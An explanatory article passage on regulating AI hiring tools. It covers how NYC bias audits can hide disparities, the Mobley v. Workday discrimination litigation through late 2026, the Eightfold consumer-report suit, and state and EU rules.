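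DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees.

### What a published audit can hide

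An employer can follow all the rules and still publish a misleading result. One reason is that many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor isn't allowed to guess these from names, so the impact ratios cover only the applicants who stated them. The auditor does have to report how many people are left out.

Suppose 10,000 people, half of them women, apply for jobs through the same tool. Suppose also that only some employers ask applicants their sex, and that the gap between men and women is larger at the employers that don't ask.

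| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 405 of 1,500 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Sex not recorded | 1,050 of 3,500 (30%) | 630 of 3,500 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,035 of 5,000 (21%) | 0.69 |

The auditor would publish a ratio of 0.90 and report 7,000 people of unknown sex. A careful reader would see that the ratio covered fewer than a third of the applicants, but nobody could work out from the report that the true ratio was 0.69.

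Combining employers can hide a problem too. The city's rules let several employers rely on one audit of a shared tool, provided that each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Here are two invented employers with complete records:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.50 |
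| B | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1.50 |
| Both | 700 of 2,000 (35%) | 650 of 2,000 (32.5%) | 0.93 |

Employer A selects women at half the rate of men, but could post a combined audit with an impact ratio of 0.93. The combined figure also hides the disadvantage to men at employer B. Separate results for each employer would reveal both gaps, though they would be less reliable for small employers.

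### Can a software vendor be liable?

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and had got none of them.

Mobley gave examples that he thought pointed to automatic rejection. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned him down for a job whose requirements, he said, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

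The federal laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. A judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, then filed a brief supporting him. It argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of its customers, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

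In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted only the second argument (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Employment agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the vacancies himself. But the laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin reasoned that when an employer delegates one of its traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable for discrimination.

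This doesn't make every software company liable. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Mobley claimed that Workday's tools went further by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers that buy the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. That a vendor can be liable for its own part in a decision partly addresses the worry that vendors and employers can escape responsibility by blaming each other.

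The judge dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mobley argued that the company knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law, knowledge without intent isn't enough. His disparate impact claims, which don't require intent, went ahead.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case. Workday objected that Mobley had never claimed that he told employers his race or age. Lin replied that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred both from his CV, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. She accepted that the tools could have used such details as proxies for race and age, but did not find that they had.

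She also counted Amazon's abandoned tool, cited in Mobley's complaint, as support for his claim that the software caused the rejections. The order describes that tool as having had a disparate impact on women, which goes beyond the public evidence. A fault in Amazon's models is also weak evidence of one in another company's software.

Mobley's 100 rejections are suggestive, but their strength as evidence depends on how likely each application was to succeed. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, figures that Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) attributes to a Workday witness. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about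 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. If the chance were only 2%, as it might be at competitive employers, about 13% would get none. A long run of rejections was enough to start a case, but it can't establish that software caused the rejections.

### The age discrimination claim

In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. Unlike an ordinary class action, a "collective" includes only people who choose to join.

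The collective is for people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

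Workday replied that nobody could qualify, because it didn't recommend or screen out applicants. Lin pointed to Workday's tool Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with a job description and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software couldn't reject anyone by itself. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

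Workday also objected that applicants had different qualifications and that each employer used the tools differently. In Lin's view, the applicants all shared the main issue of whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on people over 40. Applicants seeking a court order to stop the practice didn't have to show that they would otherwise have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could still affect who was entitled to compensation.

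Workday warned that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin answered that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants assessed with HiredScore, a set of AI tools that Workday had acquired. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

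Lin applied a low standard of proof. Preliminary approval mainly let the plaintiffs notify others, and Workday could ask her to undo it once both sides had gathered evidence.

Workday also disputes the legal basis of the age claim, arguing that the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument again in March 2026. Workday had earlier supported it with decisions by two federal appeals courts that cover other parts of the country. In July she refused to let the company appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If Workday loses at trial, it could appeal then, and a higher court could reject the age claim without deciding whether the software was biased.

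### Who has the evidence?

The plaintiffs need to know how the software scored different groups, but in May 2026 they failed to get two of the most useful sources of evidence from Workday. The first was the company's own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday said its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and that it had never submitted the results to a regulator.

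Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this didn't waive the privilege. The following month a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the company rigorously tested its products to confirm that they did not harm protected groups. The public can't check that statement against the privileged results. Maatman and his co-authors, lawyers who write for companies defending such cases, advise employers to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. If many companies follow that advice, applicants and researchers could have less evidence about hiring tools.

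The plaintiffs also wanted records of applicants to Workday's customers. In 2025 Lin had thought that Workday could probably obtain the data needed to notify people, because its contracts made an exception for court orders. Beeler ruled that this exception didn't give Workday enough control over the records for the plaintiffs to demand them from the company. Workday referred the plaintiffs to the employers for this evidence, but some of the employers had told them to ask Workday.

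Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. The reports may help to show what Workday knew, but they can't replace data on how the tools scored applicants.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for some of the delay. In an order of 14 January, Lin (2026) wrote that they had not adequately explained "troubling delays" and questioned whether they intended to invest enough resources in gathering evidence.

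### The dispute in late 2026

The case now includes claims under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed these to proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from California. She also held that the company could be directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customers were not liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026).

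The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that software can detect illness through proxies, such as a history of medical leave. But Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a new argument about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve a class action. They allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so the tools may favour applicants who resemble those staff. Workday disputes this.

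Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match and HiredScore's Spotlight rate applications, and HiredScore's Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

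The last point is a serious obstacle to a single nationwide case. If Spotlight disadvantages older applicants and Candidate Skills Match doesn't, a combined figure could mislead the court in the same way as a combined audit. Workday's claim that employers made the decisions is less convincing as a complete defence, because a low rating can affect which applications a recruiter reads. Neither side has published how often this happened.

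Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. In their written statements, applicants named 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. They reported the same experience with both groups of employers, either a rejection or no reply.

This weakens any argument that a rejection shows AI was at work, but it does much less to show that the AI treated everyone fairly. Most applications fail wherever people send them, so applicants' stories wouldn't reveal a disadvantage of a few percentage points. A lack of evidence also doesn't mean that the software didn't score someone. If applications were spread evenly over the roughly 600 employers, a person who sent 20 would have about a 98% chance of reaching at least one that had switched on a feature, though that employer might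 not have used it for the particular job.

Workday's most damaging point may be that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying people to notify, and a statistician could try a similar proxy. Without some comparison of older and younger applicants, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove a disparate impact by age.

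Lin has not ruled on these arguments from Workday. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would find it worth paying lawyers and statisticians to investigate their own rejections.

### Suing over secret scores

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, relies instead on consumer-reporting laws, which were written for credit reports and background checks and give people rights to see and dispute reports about themselves. According to Mills, the plaintiffs say that Eightfold, another vendor, created profiles and scores of applicants without telling them enough about it.

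The plaintiffs must persuade the court that a score produced by hiring software is the kind of report these laws cover. They don't have to prove that the scores discriminated against anyone. If they succeed, applicants could gain access to the information that the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to obtain. A woman who saw that a tool had rated her "low" because of a misread qualification could ask for a correction, but she couldn't tell from her own file whether the tool treated women worse than men.

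### The federal retreat

The US government has largely stopped supporting claims like Mobley's. The EEOC filed its brief in support of Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department further reduced federal support for such claims in June 2026, when it issued an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

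An executive order can't repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. Lin approved the age collective less than a month after the order. But a federal agency can investigate on its own initiative and demand records, whereas an applicant first has to suspect discrimination and find a lawyer. The federal retreat therefore most affects people who don't know that software rejected them.

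### State and European rules

Several states have passed their own rules, and the European Union has a broader law that does not yet apply to hiring tools.

| Place | Main rule for hiring tools | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California | State discrimination law covers automated systems, and employers must keep related records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must give notice when they use it | In force since January 2026 |
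| Colorado | New law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act | Signed in May 2026 |
| Connecticut | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | In force since October 2026 |
| European Union | Makers and users of high-risk AI must manage its risks and provide human oversight | Applies to hiring from December 2027 |

The Illinois law amends the state's Human Rights Act (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). It covers a tool's effects, so an employer can break it without intending to discriminate. It also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. This rule is unusually specific, but the many other proxies on a CV are covered only by the law's general ban on discrimination.

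California's regulations treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, much as Lin did under federal law. They also make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination claim, so an employer that wants credit for its tests has a reason to disclose them.

Connecticut's civil rights commission may likewise consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, but good results don't guarantee protection, according to Mills. The state also bans employers from using AI as a defence, which Mills calls the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state. The ban's practical effect may be modest, because US employers already couldn't escape responsibility by delegating hiring to someone else, as Lin noted in 2024, but it removes any doubt that the same applies to software.

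Connecticut's law may cover more hiring tools than New York City's. It applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" that "meaningfully alters" an employment decision. New York City's rules generally require the output to outweigh every other criterion, but a ranking could meet Connecticut's test without doing so. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will also have to tell applicants a tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses them. Like New York City's notice, this disclosure will help only if employers admit that the law covers them.

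Colorado's 2024 act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced that act in May 2026. Mills attributes the reasonable care duty to the Colorado law without distinguishing the old version from the new one, so this is weak evidence that the replacement kept the duty.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee it. Unlike Local Law 144, the act places duties on the developer before the product goes on sale, so an applicant wouldn't need to discover a fault first. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in Europe have to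 rely on existing discrimination and data protection law.
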